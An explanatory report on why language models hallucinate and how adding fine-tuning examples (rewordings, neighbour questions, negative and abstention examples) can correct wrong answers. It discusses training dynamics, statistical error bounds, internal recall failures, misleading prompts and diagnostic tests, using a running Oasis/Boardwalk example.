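# Correcting language-model hallucinations by adding training examples

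## Hallucinations, training examples and what counts as a correction

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT produce their answers this way. Some of those answers are false but read just like the true ones, and researchers call these false answers hallucinations.

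An obvious way to correct hallucinations is to collect the questions that a model got wrong, write similar questions with the right answers, and train the model on them. Sometimes this works, sometimes it changes only the answer to the original question, and sometimes it causes new errors on questions nobody was checking. The outcome depends a good deal on why the model got the question wrong.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that, without a search engine or other tool, the most advanced models still hallucinate on short, simple factual questions with a clear answer. One of their examples is the question of which US television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debuted on.

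### Pretraining and fine-tuning

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hallucination research, puts the amount at trillions of tokens from the web, including fabricated and outdated material. None of this text is labeled as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes. Training therefore adjusts the parameters in the same way for a false sentence in a forum post as for a true one.

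Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions or instructions, each paired with the response the developer wants. The arithmetic is nearly the same as in pretraining, but developers have much more control over the data, because a team can write and check a few thousand examples but can't check the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. That makes fine-tuning a natural place to start for someone with a list of wrong answers to correct.

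### Which wrong answers are hallucinations

"Hallucination" used to have a narrower meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. As models became more capable, the meaning widened to include false statements about the world.

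Researchers still use the older meanings of "hallucination", which can lead them to opposite judgments about the same output. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher might not, because it is true.

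Zhang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of hallucination, in which the output conflicts with the user's input, the model's own earlier output, or established facts. The rest of this discussion covers only conflicts with fact. In their example, a model wrongly names Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II of Portugal. They also count statements that nobody can verify as hallucinations, whereas Liu and colleagues require the claim to be false and keep "unknown" as a separate verdict.

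Yona and colleagues use "hallucination" only for confident errors, meaning wrong information given without a suitable qualification. From here on, this report also uses the word for a false statement that a model presents as fact, without expressing doubt. If a model wrongly answers "It may have been Queen Urraca, but I'm not sure", that is an error but not a hallucination. Researchers call "I don't know" an abstention, which is neither an error nor a hallucination.

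### One training step on one question

Calderon and colleagues supply a question that can serve as an example throughout. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues ask which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The right answer is Oasis. Suppose that a model answers The Smiths. (That wrong answer is an invention for illustration, and so are the probabilities that follow.)

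Suppose also that only three answers have non-negligible probability: The Smiths with 0.60, Oasis with 0.30 and The Stone Roses with 0.10. If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, it will give the correct answer, Oasis, about three times in ten. Saying that the model "gets this question wrong" therefore means that it gets it wrong about seven times in ten.

A fine-tuning example for this case consists of the question followed by "Oasis". Training needs a measure of how badly the model predicts that answer, and the usual measure is the next-token loss. For a question $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$ it is

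$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_l \mid x, y_{<l}),$$

where $\pi(y_l \mid x, y_{<l})$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the right answer, given the question and the tokens of the right answer so far. The loss is zero if the model gives every token a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities shrink. To keep the arithmetic small, treat each band's name as a single token. (In practice a name often takes several, and The Smiths and The Stone Roses may well share their first.) The loss is then $-\log 0.30$, or about 1.20.

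The model does not produce probabilities directly. It produces a score $z_i$ for each candidate, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

A training step moves the scores in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) derives the standard result that the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is the vector of probabilities minus a vector that is 1 for the right answer and 0 elsewhere. Here the gradient is 0.60 for The Smiths, 0.30 − 1 = −0.70 for Oasis and 0.10 for The Stone Roses. A step of size one subtracts these numbers from the scores.

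| Candidate answer | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Smiths | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.32 |
| Oasis | 0.30 | +0.70 | 0.59 |
| The Stone Roses | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.09 |

Oasis is now the most probable answer, and the loss has dropped to about 0.53. The training example never mentioned The Smiths, but the probability of that answer still fell because the three probabilities must sum to one. It fell the most because it started the highest. A second step of the same size would raise the score for Oasis by only 0.41, because its probability is now closer to one, and would bring that probability to about 0.74.

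### Why other answers move too

The table leaves out one important effect. Training on the Boardwalk question changes parameters that also produce the scores for every other question, so other answers shift as well.

Ren writes the effect of one small step as a product. If the model trains on example $u$, its log-probabilities for some other example $o$ change by roughly

$$-\eta \, \mathcal{A}(o)\, \mathcal{K}(o,u)\, \mathcal{G}(u).$$

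Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathcal{G}(u)$ is the gap from the table, the probabilities minus the right answer. $\mathcal{A}(o)$ adjusts the result so that the probabilities still sum to one. The term of most interest is $\mathcal{K}(o,u)$, which measures how far the two examples depend on the same parameters in the same way. The larger it is, the more training on $u$ also shifts the probabilities for $o$, whether or not that is desirable. When it is close to zero, they barely change.

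In a toy example, Ren took a network that classifies handwritten digits and trained it for one step on a picture of a 4. The network then assigned more probability to "4" when given a picture of a 9, which looks rather like a 4, but its output for a 0 hardly changed.

Something similar happens in language models. Ren fine-tuned models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 assistant-style conversations and, for 500 of the prompts, tracked the probability of many possible responses. Some of these responses were right answers to other training prompts and made no sense as replies to the prompt in question. Their probability still rose throughout training, though more slowly than that of the right answer.

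Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, offer this as a possible reason why fine-tuning strengthens hallucinations in which the model answers question A with a phrase or fact from the answer to question B. They call the explanation hypothetical, and caution seems right because the models were small and conversations of this sort differ greatly from one-line factual questions. Still, it suggests checking, after training on "Oasis", whether the model has started to give Oasis as the answer for other clubs. Facts that the model already knew are also at risk more generally. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that a model becomes more prone to hallucinate as it learns new facts in fine-tuning.

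### Four things that "similar examples" can mean

Advice to add examples like the one the model got wrong is ambiguous. At least four quite different training examples fit the description.

| Kind of example | Question | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Which group made its live debut at the Boardwalk? | Oasis |
| Neighbour question | The same question about another club | The band that did start there |
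| Negative example | The Boardwalk question | The Smiths, marked as wrong |
| Abstention example | A similar question that the model cannot answer | "I don't know" |

A rewording restates the original question in different words. Each rewording contains the missing answer, and training on it pushes the model directly towards answering "Oasis".

A neighbour question is a question of the same kind about a different subject. Its answer contains neither Oasis nor the Boardwalk, so training on it can affect the Boardwalk question only through the shared parameters. This training could conceivably help if the model has stored the fact about Oasis but fails to produce it, but it can't supply the fact if the model hasn't stored it.

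A negative example lowers the probability of The Smiths. On its own it does not contain the right answer either, and the lost probability moves to other answers, which can include The Stone Roses. Preference training uses pairs of answers with one marked as better, so the developer can pair the wrong answer with the right one to show both which answer to avoid and which to prefer.

An abstention example concerns whether the model should answer, and contains no information about which band is correct. Zhang and colleagues list unhelpful "I don't know" answers as a separate problem from hallucination, but most people would prefer an abstention to a wrong answer.

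### How far a correction reaches

If the fine-tuned model answers Oasis when asked the Boardwalk question again in the same words, it has succeeded at the lowest level. This proves very little, since the model has just trained on those exact words.

The next level is whether the correction holds for rewordings that were not among the training examples. A model that answers Oasis to one phrasing and The Smiths to another phrasing of the same question has learned a response to a particular sentence, and arguably has not learned the fact.

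Other questions have answers that follow from the fact. Some reverse it, such as "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" Calderon and colleagues mention that a model can get this direction right and still fail when asked who first played at the Boardwalk. A two-hop question, such as "In which city did Oasis play its first gig?", also requires a second fact. The model has to combine the club's name with its location.

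Calderon and colleagues turn part of this into a strict test. They credit a model with knowing a fact only if it passes four questions, two in each direction with different phrasings, and to pass a question it must answer correctly in more than half of the gradable responses out of eight attempts. (At a probability of 0.30 the model in the example would usually fail the Boardwalk question. At 0.59 it would pass more often than not.)

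Phrasing had no significant effect across 13 models, but direction mattered for nearly all of them. Without intermediate reasoning, GPT-5 could answer 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. The phrasing result doesn't show that a model can handle rewordings of a fact it learned from only a handful of fine-tuning examples. The tested facts came from Wikipedia and similar pretraining text, where a model may well have seen the same fact in many forms.

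People who add examples usually hope for the highest level, where the model also stops making errors of the same kind about clubs and bands that the training set never mentioned. The fact about Oasis implies nothing about who first played anywhere else, so if errors on neighbour questions do go away, training must have changed something broader, perhaps how well the model recalls facts it has already learned or how readily it guesses.

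At every level, a correction should not introduce new errors elsewhere, and checking this requires counting wrong answers as well as right ones. OpenAI reported results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The newer model is slightly worse if only right answers are counted, but it made about a third as many errors.

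Yona and colleagues recommend tracking accuracy on attempted questions alongside overall accuracy. The newer model answers about 46% of its attempted questions correctly, compared with 24% for the older one. Neither measure is enough alone, because a model can reach zero hallucinations by refusing every question it is not certain about. The fine-tuning run that removes The Smiths from the model's answer to the Boardwalk question could also make it answer "I don't know" to questions it used to get right.

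## Why wrong answers have several causes

A model could answer The Smiths to the Boardwalk question for several different reasons. The right answer may have been too rare in the pretraining text, or a false one may have been more common. The model may have stored the right answer but failed to select it, or it may have copied the name from a document in the prompt. Later stages of training can also contribute to wrong answers, through grading that rewards guessing over abstaining and through fine-tuning that damages facts the model used to get right. The reply looks the same in every case, so telling the causes apart takes tests. They are worth the effort because a training example that fixes one cause can be useless against another.

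### Facts that are too rare to learn

OpenAI published a proof in 2025 that a model trained only on true sentences would still write some false ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave the peer-reviewed version in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

The proof compares writing with classifying. Take all the plausible statements that a model might produce and divide them into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. Now set up a classification task. Half the time the classifier receives a valid statement drawn from the training distribution, half the time an error picked at random from $E$, and it has to label each one valid or not. Any language model can do this job: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The result is

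$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of errors in what the model writes and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of statements that it misclassifies.

Suppose the classifier accepts a tenth of all errors as valid. Each of those has a probability above $1/|E|$, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model writes. Suppose the classifier also rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training distribution. If the model's probabilities match the training text overall, about a tenth of what it writes must also be statements the classifier rejects. Nearly all of that tenth is errors too, because each rejected statement has a probability of at most $1/|E|$ and there are far fewer valid statements than errors. The model therefore writes errors about a fifth of the time, which is twice the classifier's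 error rate.

The last term, $\delta$, expresses the "if" condition. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and the total probability the training distribution assigns to them. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration (a calibrated model is right about 60% of the time when it assigns a probability of 0.60). Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small, because if it were large, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors but has a large $\delta$, so the theorem does not imply that a finished chatbot must hallucinate.

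Birthdays illustrate how the classification errors arise. A person's birthday could be any of 365 dates, and no pattern connects names to dates. If the pretraining text never gives someone's birthday, the model can do no better than guess, and its guess will nearly always be wrong. OpenAI asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if the model knew it. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

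How often will a question concern somebody whose birthday is missing? An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of samples that occur exactly once. If many birthdays made it into the text only once, many others probably just missed getting in. With $s$ for that share and $N$ for the number of birthday statements in the training text, OpenAI's bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, becomes

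$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Suppose the text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only mention of a person's birthday. Then $s$ is 0.20, the two correction terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, and with $\delta$ at zero the model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. OpenAI shows that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this case, so the 18% minimum could not be raised by much. With one million statements and the same $s$, the guaranteed minimum drops below 8%, and with a thousand the formula guarantees no minimum.

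The unavoidable errors concern birthdays that the text never mentions, not those it mentions once. The single mentions only help to estimate how many birthdays are missing. In simulations, Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved hallucination in some cases but made calibration worse.

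When a model answers wrongly because it lacks a fact, an added training example has to store that fact in the model's parameters. OpenAI's theorem assumes that the right answers are independent, and under that assumption even a million questions about other people's birthdays carry no information about Kalai's birthday.

### Falsehoods in the training text

The birthday result assumes that the pretraining text contains no errors, but real text contains many. Suppose the text contains ten answers to the Boardwalk question: The Smiths six times, Oasis (the correct answer) three times and The Stone Roses once. The next-token loss on those ten answers is lowest when the model gives the three bands probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, as in the earlier example. A model with these probabilities has learned its data perfectly but still gives a false answer seven times in ten.

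In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, the best-known test of how far models mimic human falsehoods. It pairs each question with plausible but false answers. Models have changed since then, and OpenAI notes that training after pretraining reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Later work suggests that these errors also differ internally from ordinary factual mistakes. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) compares wrong answers on TruthfulQA with wrong answers on NQ-Open, a set of direct factual questions. Based on the model's internal activity, it links the TruthfulQA errors to weak checking of misleading premises and the associations they triggered, and the NQ-Open errors to poor coordination among the parts of the model that recall facts. "Checking" and "coordination" are interpretations,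 so the evidence that the activity patterns differ is stronger than the evidence for what each one means. A wrong answer on TruthfulQA also doesn't prove that the model copied anything. Proving that would require finding the falsehood in the training text.

A model can even pick up a falsehood that nobody wrote. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago". That association can lead a model to say correctly that he studied there and wrongly that he was born there.

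When a model has learned a falsehood, an added example has to supply the truth and also outweigh the false answer. The difficulty depends on the starting probabilities. In the earlier example, one training step took Oasis from 0.30 to 0.59. If The Smiths had started at 0.95 and Oasis at 0.01, the same step would have taken Oasis only to about 0.06. The falsehood has probably also appeared in many wordings, and the correction has to hold in all of them. A negative example is useful here because it directly lowers the probability of the false answer.

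### Failures inside the model

Sometimes a model's parameters contain the right answer, but the model fails to output it. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main parts each. Attention moves information from one token's position to another. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately, and earlier research locates much of a model's factual knowledge there. The model recalls a fact in two steps. As it processes the subject, say Paris, MLPs in the lower layers retrieve things associated with it. Attention in the upper layers then selects the one that answers the question.

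*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) investigated which step fails when an answer is wrong. The researchers gave about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank queries to three models and counted every wrong top prediction as a hallucination, however low its probability. They then used the logit lens, which converts a layer's intermediate output into next-token probabilities as if it were the final output. If the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in the MLP output of at least one layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved the fact but failed to select it. Otherwise, they concluded that the model had retrieved too little about the subject.

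| Model | Wrong answers | Too little retrieved about the subject | Right answer retrieved but not selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B) | 25,478 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia (6.9B) | 31,110 | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 23,831 | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Yu and colleagues supported the split with a causal test. They added random noise to the subject's input and kept the cases where the noise tipped the model towards the right answer. They then copied individual internal states between the runs to find which carried the error. These were mostly MLP outputs in the lower layers for retrieval failures, and mostly attention outputs in the upper layers, just before the answer, for selection failures.

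The outward signs partly support this distinction. When selection failed, noise corrected the answer more easily than when retrieval failed, and the subject was much more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one. Yu and colleagues also write that the models were less certain when retrieval failed, but their averages show the opposite. Entropy, which rises with uncertainty, averaged 4.54 for retrieval failures and 4.76 for selection failures.

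The percentages in the table may not be fully reliable. For Llama-2, the top 1% of the vocabulary is 320 tokens, and a common city or country might rank that high for almost any subject even if the model hasn't stored the particular fact. Yu and colleagues warn that the logit lens is only approximate, particularly in early layers.

Cheang and colleagues classified errors differently and tested newer models. They blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how much the predicted answers changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, meaning that the model had relied on something it had learned about the subject. They called the other errors unassociated. LLaMA-3-8B made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors, so only 16% of its errors relied strongly on the subject, whereas Yu and colleagues found a failure of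 selection in 78% of Llama-2's errors.

These results contradict each other less than they appear to. Cheang and colleagues didn't check whether the model contained the right answer, and their cutoff, the average for correct answers, is strict because many correct answers also fall below it. The studies also used different queries. The comparison shows that nobody should quote either percentage as the general share of recall failures.

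LLaMA-3's errors varied greatly with how well known the subject was. For the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, 94% of its answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most-viewed subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%. A list of wrong answers from real users may therefore contain more associated errors than a list drawn from obscure facts.

The distinction also affects what training can do. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3 to abstain on 1,000 questions with unassociated errors, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it abstained on 82% of those with unassociated errors, but only 28% of those with associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it still abstained on only 33% of new questions with associated errors. Associated errors look much like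 correct answers internally, so the model has little basis for learning to tell them apart.

Yu and colleagues tried to correct answers. They fine-tuned each model on the right answers to questions it had got wrong, and then asked those questions again in new wordings. With Llama-2 and questions that people had typed into Google, ordinary fine-tuning produced the right answer to 41.8% of the rewordings, and the model still answered 82.3% of the questions it had got right before. They then added a second loss aimed at the two steps of recall:

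$$-\sum_{l \in L_m} \log p_m^{(l)}(y \mid x) \;-\; \sum_{l \in L_a} \log \frac{p_a^{(l)}(y \mid x)}{p_a^{(l)}(y' \mid x)}.$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, $y'$ is the wrong one, and $p_m^{(l)}$ and $p_a^{(l)}$ are the probabilities that the logit lens gives for the MLP and attention outputs in layer $l$. The first sum strengthens the right answer during retrieval, and the second raises it above the wrong one during selection. With this addition, Llama-2 kept 95.5% of its earlier right answers and answered 47.6% of the rewordings correctly, which is an improvement but still less than half.

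MEND, a method that makes targeted changes to a model's parameters, did nearly as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the Google questions. On TruthfulQA, however, Llama-2 kept only 40.5% of its earlier right answers after MEND, compared with 96.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results to the false answers in TruthfulQA, which the model has to tell apart from the true one.

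If selection fails, an added example has to change which retrieved association the model selects, but it does not need to supply the fact. The attention parameters that make this selection are also used for other subjects, so neighbour questions could in principle help, unlike when a birthday is missing. Yu and colleagues tested rewordings of the same questions, so their results do not show whether neighbour questions help. If retrieval fails, the parameters may lack the fact, or they may hold it in a form that the question's wording does not retrieve.

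### Misleading text in the prompt

An answer can also go wrong because of the text the model is working from, which includes the user's question, any documents supplied with it and the part of the answer the model has already written. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) ran one experiment on a false statement in a supplied text and another on a false statement in the model's own answer.

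To test the effect of false statements in the supplied text, researchers compared two families of models, Pythia and Mamba. Pythia uses attention, while Mamba uses a state-space design, which carries information forward in a running summary of the text. Both families learned from the same corpus with the same tokenizer, so the researchers could pair models of similar size. They took 111 facts, such as the capital of Australia, and placed a false version ("Sydney") among unrelated true statements in texts of 9 or 31 lines. Each false version appeared in six texts, giving 666 chances to repeat a falsehood.

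| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Facts known without the text, of 111 | Falsehoods repeated, of 666 |
|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 41 / 54 | 646 / 427 |
| 1B / 790M | 27 / 97 | 653 / 542 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 83 / 105 | 648 / 186 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95 / 103 | 650 / 566 |

The Pythia models repeated nearly every falsehood. Mamba's better knowledge doesn't explain why it repeated fewer, because the difference remained when Sadi and colleagues counted only facts that both models in a pair knew. On those facts, in the longer texts, the larger Pythia repeated 264 of 279 falsehoods and the larger Mamba repeated 210. Mamba also didn't simply fail to read the line. When the text contained a true statement that the 2.8B Mamba did not already know, it usually repeated the statement correctly, though this check rests on only eight facts.

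All of these are base models, without instruction training, and none has more than three billion parameters. Sadi and colleagues also point out that the two designs differ in more than attention, and that the texts were artificial and only in English. Each prompt began with worked examples that called for an answer from the text alone, so a model that replied "Sydney" was arguably following the prompt. The experiment establishes that design affects how often a falsehood in the text ends up in the answer. It is weaker evidence of how often a current chatbot would follow an inaccurate document over its own knowledge.

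In their second experiment, Sadi and colleagues used larger, instruction-trained models: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B. From the models' answers to 200 obscure questions, they collected 111 in which the model stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They replaced the first wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

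Two controls suggest that the models mostly did not know the right fact, rather than knowing it and being misled by their own early mistake. When the researchers asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right in only 2 of the 111 cases. Replacing the first wrong fact with a different wrong fact also worked about as well as replacing it with the right one. After the different wrong fact, 60.8% of answers had no later error, compared with 54.6% after the right fact, a difference well within chance.

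It is unclear why any replacement helps. It may break a chain of claims that fitted the original error, or some later errors may be separate inventions that happen to occur less often after a new opening. Sadi and colleagues note that their obscure questions are the least suitable for finding models trapped by their own mistakes, and that ALLaM-2-7B supplied 72 of the 111 answers. In 2024 Zhang and others had built a similar test from facts the models knew, and in that test the models did reject some of their own claims when asked about them separately.

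Adding an example that pairs the bare Boardwalk question with "Oasis" would do little for a model that already answers correctly without a misleading document. The example would have to include such a document and still have "Oasis" as its target, so that training changes how the model weighs the text against what it has stored. This could easily go too far, since a model that learns to discount documents will also ignore correct ones. For long answers, supplying the right first fact is often not enough, as nearly half of the answers in the second experiment still went wrong after it was in place.

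### Whether one statistical account is enough

Kalai and colleagues present their theorem as a unifying account of hallucination, and there is a good case for it. The inequality holds for language models of any design, and every false statement counts towards the same error rate, whatever went wrong inside the model. Rare facts, false training text, unfamiliar questions and models that fit a pattern badly are all well-known causes of misclassification, and OpenAI discusses each of them. On this view, the causes above are different ways of failing to separate true statements from false ones.

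Sadi and colleagues have a result that fits this view. Without any supplied text, the 2.8B Pythia and Mamba models each answered 3 of 200 obscure questions correctly, and they gave wrong answers to 182 of the same questions. Changing the design made no visible difference when the facts were too rare. (With scores so close to zero, though, a modest difference would have been hard to see.)

This account leaves out much of what someone choosing training examples needs to know. The theorem gives only a minimum error rate. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once and a model gets half of all birthdays wrong, rarity guarantees about 20 percentage points of that error, but the theorem alone does not identify the cause of the other 30. It also concerns models that are still calibrated, as they tend to be right after pretraining. For finished chatbots, Kalai and colleagues rely on a separate argument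 about grading.

The birthday result also depends on birthdays having no pattern to learn. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that an earlier version of the theory treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model can work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen the comparison. Many scientific facts fall between these two cases. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, the models made more correct discoveries if the training set contained more facts that appeared only once. So a model can sometimes make a good guess at a fact that is absent from its training data, and neighbour questions may teach it something useful about such facts.

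The theorem gives the same weight to errors that need different repairs, which matters most for choosing examples. Asked in ten trials how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. OpenAI attributes this to a poor model rather than a missing fact, partly because the model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spells the word letter by letter and arrives at 1. Training DeepSeek-V3 on the answer "1" might correct its count for that word but not for others. An example that shows a word spelled out before the count would be more likely to help with other words, because it changes how the model reaches the answer.

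## Finding the cause of a particular wrong answer

A developer who has only the wrong answer "The Smiths" can narrow down its cause by asking more questions. If the prompt contained documents, the developer can start by removing them and asking again. If the model now answers Oasis, a misleading document probably caused the error. If it still answers The Smiths, the developer next needs to find out whether the model has the fact at all. Several groups have built tests for this, but they define "having the fact" differently, and the same model can pass one test and fail another.

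### Asking the same question many times

A single reply is weak evidence because the model picks its answers partly at random. Gekhman and colleagues therefore collect 170 answers to each question. Their method, SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), places the question after four other questions of the same kind, shown with their right answers, and repeats this with ten different random sets of these examples. With each set, the model answers once at temperature 0 and 16 times at temperature 0.5. Temperature divides the model's scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. At 0 the model always gives its most probable answer, while at 0.5 it favors probable answers more than usual but still sometimes gives others.

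| Category | Ten answers at temperature 0 | 160 answers at temperature 0.5 | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | At least one right | 17% |
| Unknown | None right | None right | 36% |

The shares are for Google's PaLM 2-S model on EntityQuestions, a set of questions generated from a database of facts. When asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model gave the correct answer, Punta Gorda, after some sets of examples and Belmopan after others, so the fact is MaybeKnown. From here on, "known" refers to facts in any of the first three categories and "unknown" to facts in the last.

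For the imaginary Boardwalk model, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and rescales them to sum to one. The Smiths then has a probability of 0.78, Oasis 0.20 and The Stone Roses 0.02. If the worked examples don't change the probabilities, the model always answers The Smiths at temperature 0 but answers Oasis about one time in five at 0.5, so the fact is WeaklyKnown. If The Smiths had started at 0.95 and Oasis at 0.01, a temperature of 0.5 would have cut the probability of Oasis to about 0.0001. All 160 samples would then probably miss it, and the fact would count as Unknown even though the model gives Oasis a small probability.

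Gekhman and colleagues checked the Unknown category by fine-tuning the model on other questions and testing it again. It answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. That accuracy was higher when they classified facts with fewer than ten sets of examples, which suggests that a shorter test misclassifies more known facts as Unknown. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) classify facts the same way for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and keep only the HighlyKnown and Unknown ones.

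SLiCK changes the worked examples but never the wording of the question, so it can't distinguish a fact the model lacks from one that this wording fails to bring out. It can also count a lucky guess as knowledge. When asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, PaLM 2-S answered film director, actor and musician as well as journalist, the right answer. Because there are few common professions, a model that guesses often enough will name the right one.

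Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, use a shorter check, with one answer at temperature 0 and five at 0.5. They conclude that the model has the fact if all six answers are right and lacks it if none are, and they set mixed results aside. The imaginary Boardwalk model would produce no right answers about a third of the time and a mixed result otherwise, so whether it was judged to lack a fact that SLiCK classes as WeaklyKnown would depend on chance.

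Simhi and colleagues then looked for prompts that made a model fail on facts it had just given correctly six times. One prompt told the model to be entirely factual, and another put the request in the voice of an invented person. A third, full of typos, described a weak student who only needed to pass a test. The fourth placed three wrongly answered questions before the real one. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters got 4–24% of these facts wrong, most often after the wrongly answered questions. Even the instruction to be factual caused errors, such as when Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

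Next the researchers took 500 errors of each kind and added another instruction, asking for factual and precise answers whatever was wrong with the text. This corrected 9–51% of the errors on facts the models had, depending on the model, question set and original prompt, but only 0.8–3.2% of the errors on facts they lacked. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions. The models had already answered each question in the first group correctly six times under an ordinary prompt, so almost any change might return them to their usual answer. If a new instruction fixes an error, the model very likely has the fact, but if it doesn't, the model may still have it, since about half or more of the errors on known facts remained after the instruction was added.

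A diagnosis also applies only to the model that produced the error. When two models had learned the same facts, they made errors on largely different ones. The overlap between their errors was 0.1 to 0.36, where 1 means identical sets.

### Rewording the question

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) also change the question's wording in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* They reviewed 91 papers on hallucination from five major conferences and found that 15% concluded the model needed outside knowledge. Most of those papers had never checked whether rewording the question would have been enough.

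Their test takes a question that the model answered wrongly and asks it in about ten different wordings at a low temperature. If any rewording produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. This corresponds to a recall failure, a wrong answer about a fact that the model can produce under other conditions. (The name comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", even though they know it was Noah.) If no rewording produces the right answer but the model expresses doubt at least once, they call the error expressed uncertainty. If the model never gives the right answer and never expresses doubt, they call it confabulation, and the model probably lacks the fact or can't retrieve it.

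Kim and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B with two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They wrote 30 rewordings of each question and found that labels based on ten agreed well with labels based on all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They also labeled every error twice, first with instructions that asked only for an answer, then with an added instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know".

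| Label | Share of errors, answer only | Corrected | Share of errors, doubt invited | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 29.5% | 64% | 30.4% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 3.9% | 4% | 2.2% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 0.0% | 32% | 0.4% |

The invitation changed the label of most of the confabulations to "expressed uncertainty". This result is weaker than it looks because one expression of doubt, under any wording, is enough for that label. The model may have stated its original wrong answer with full confidence, and that answer is still a hallucination.

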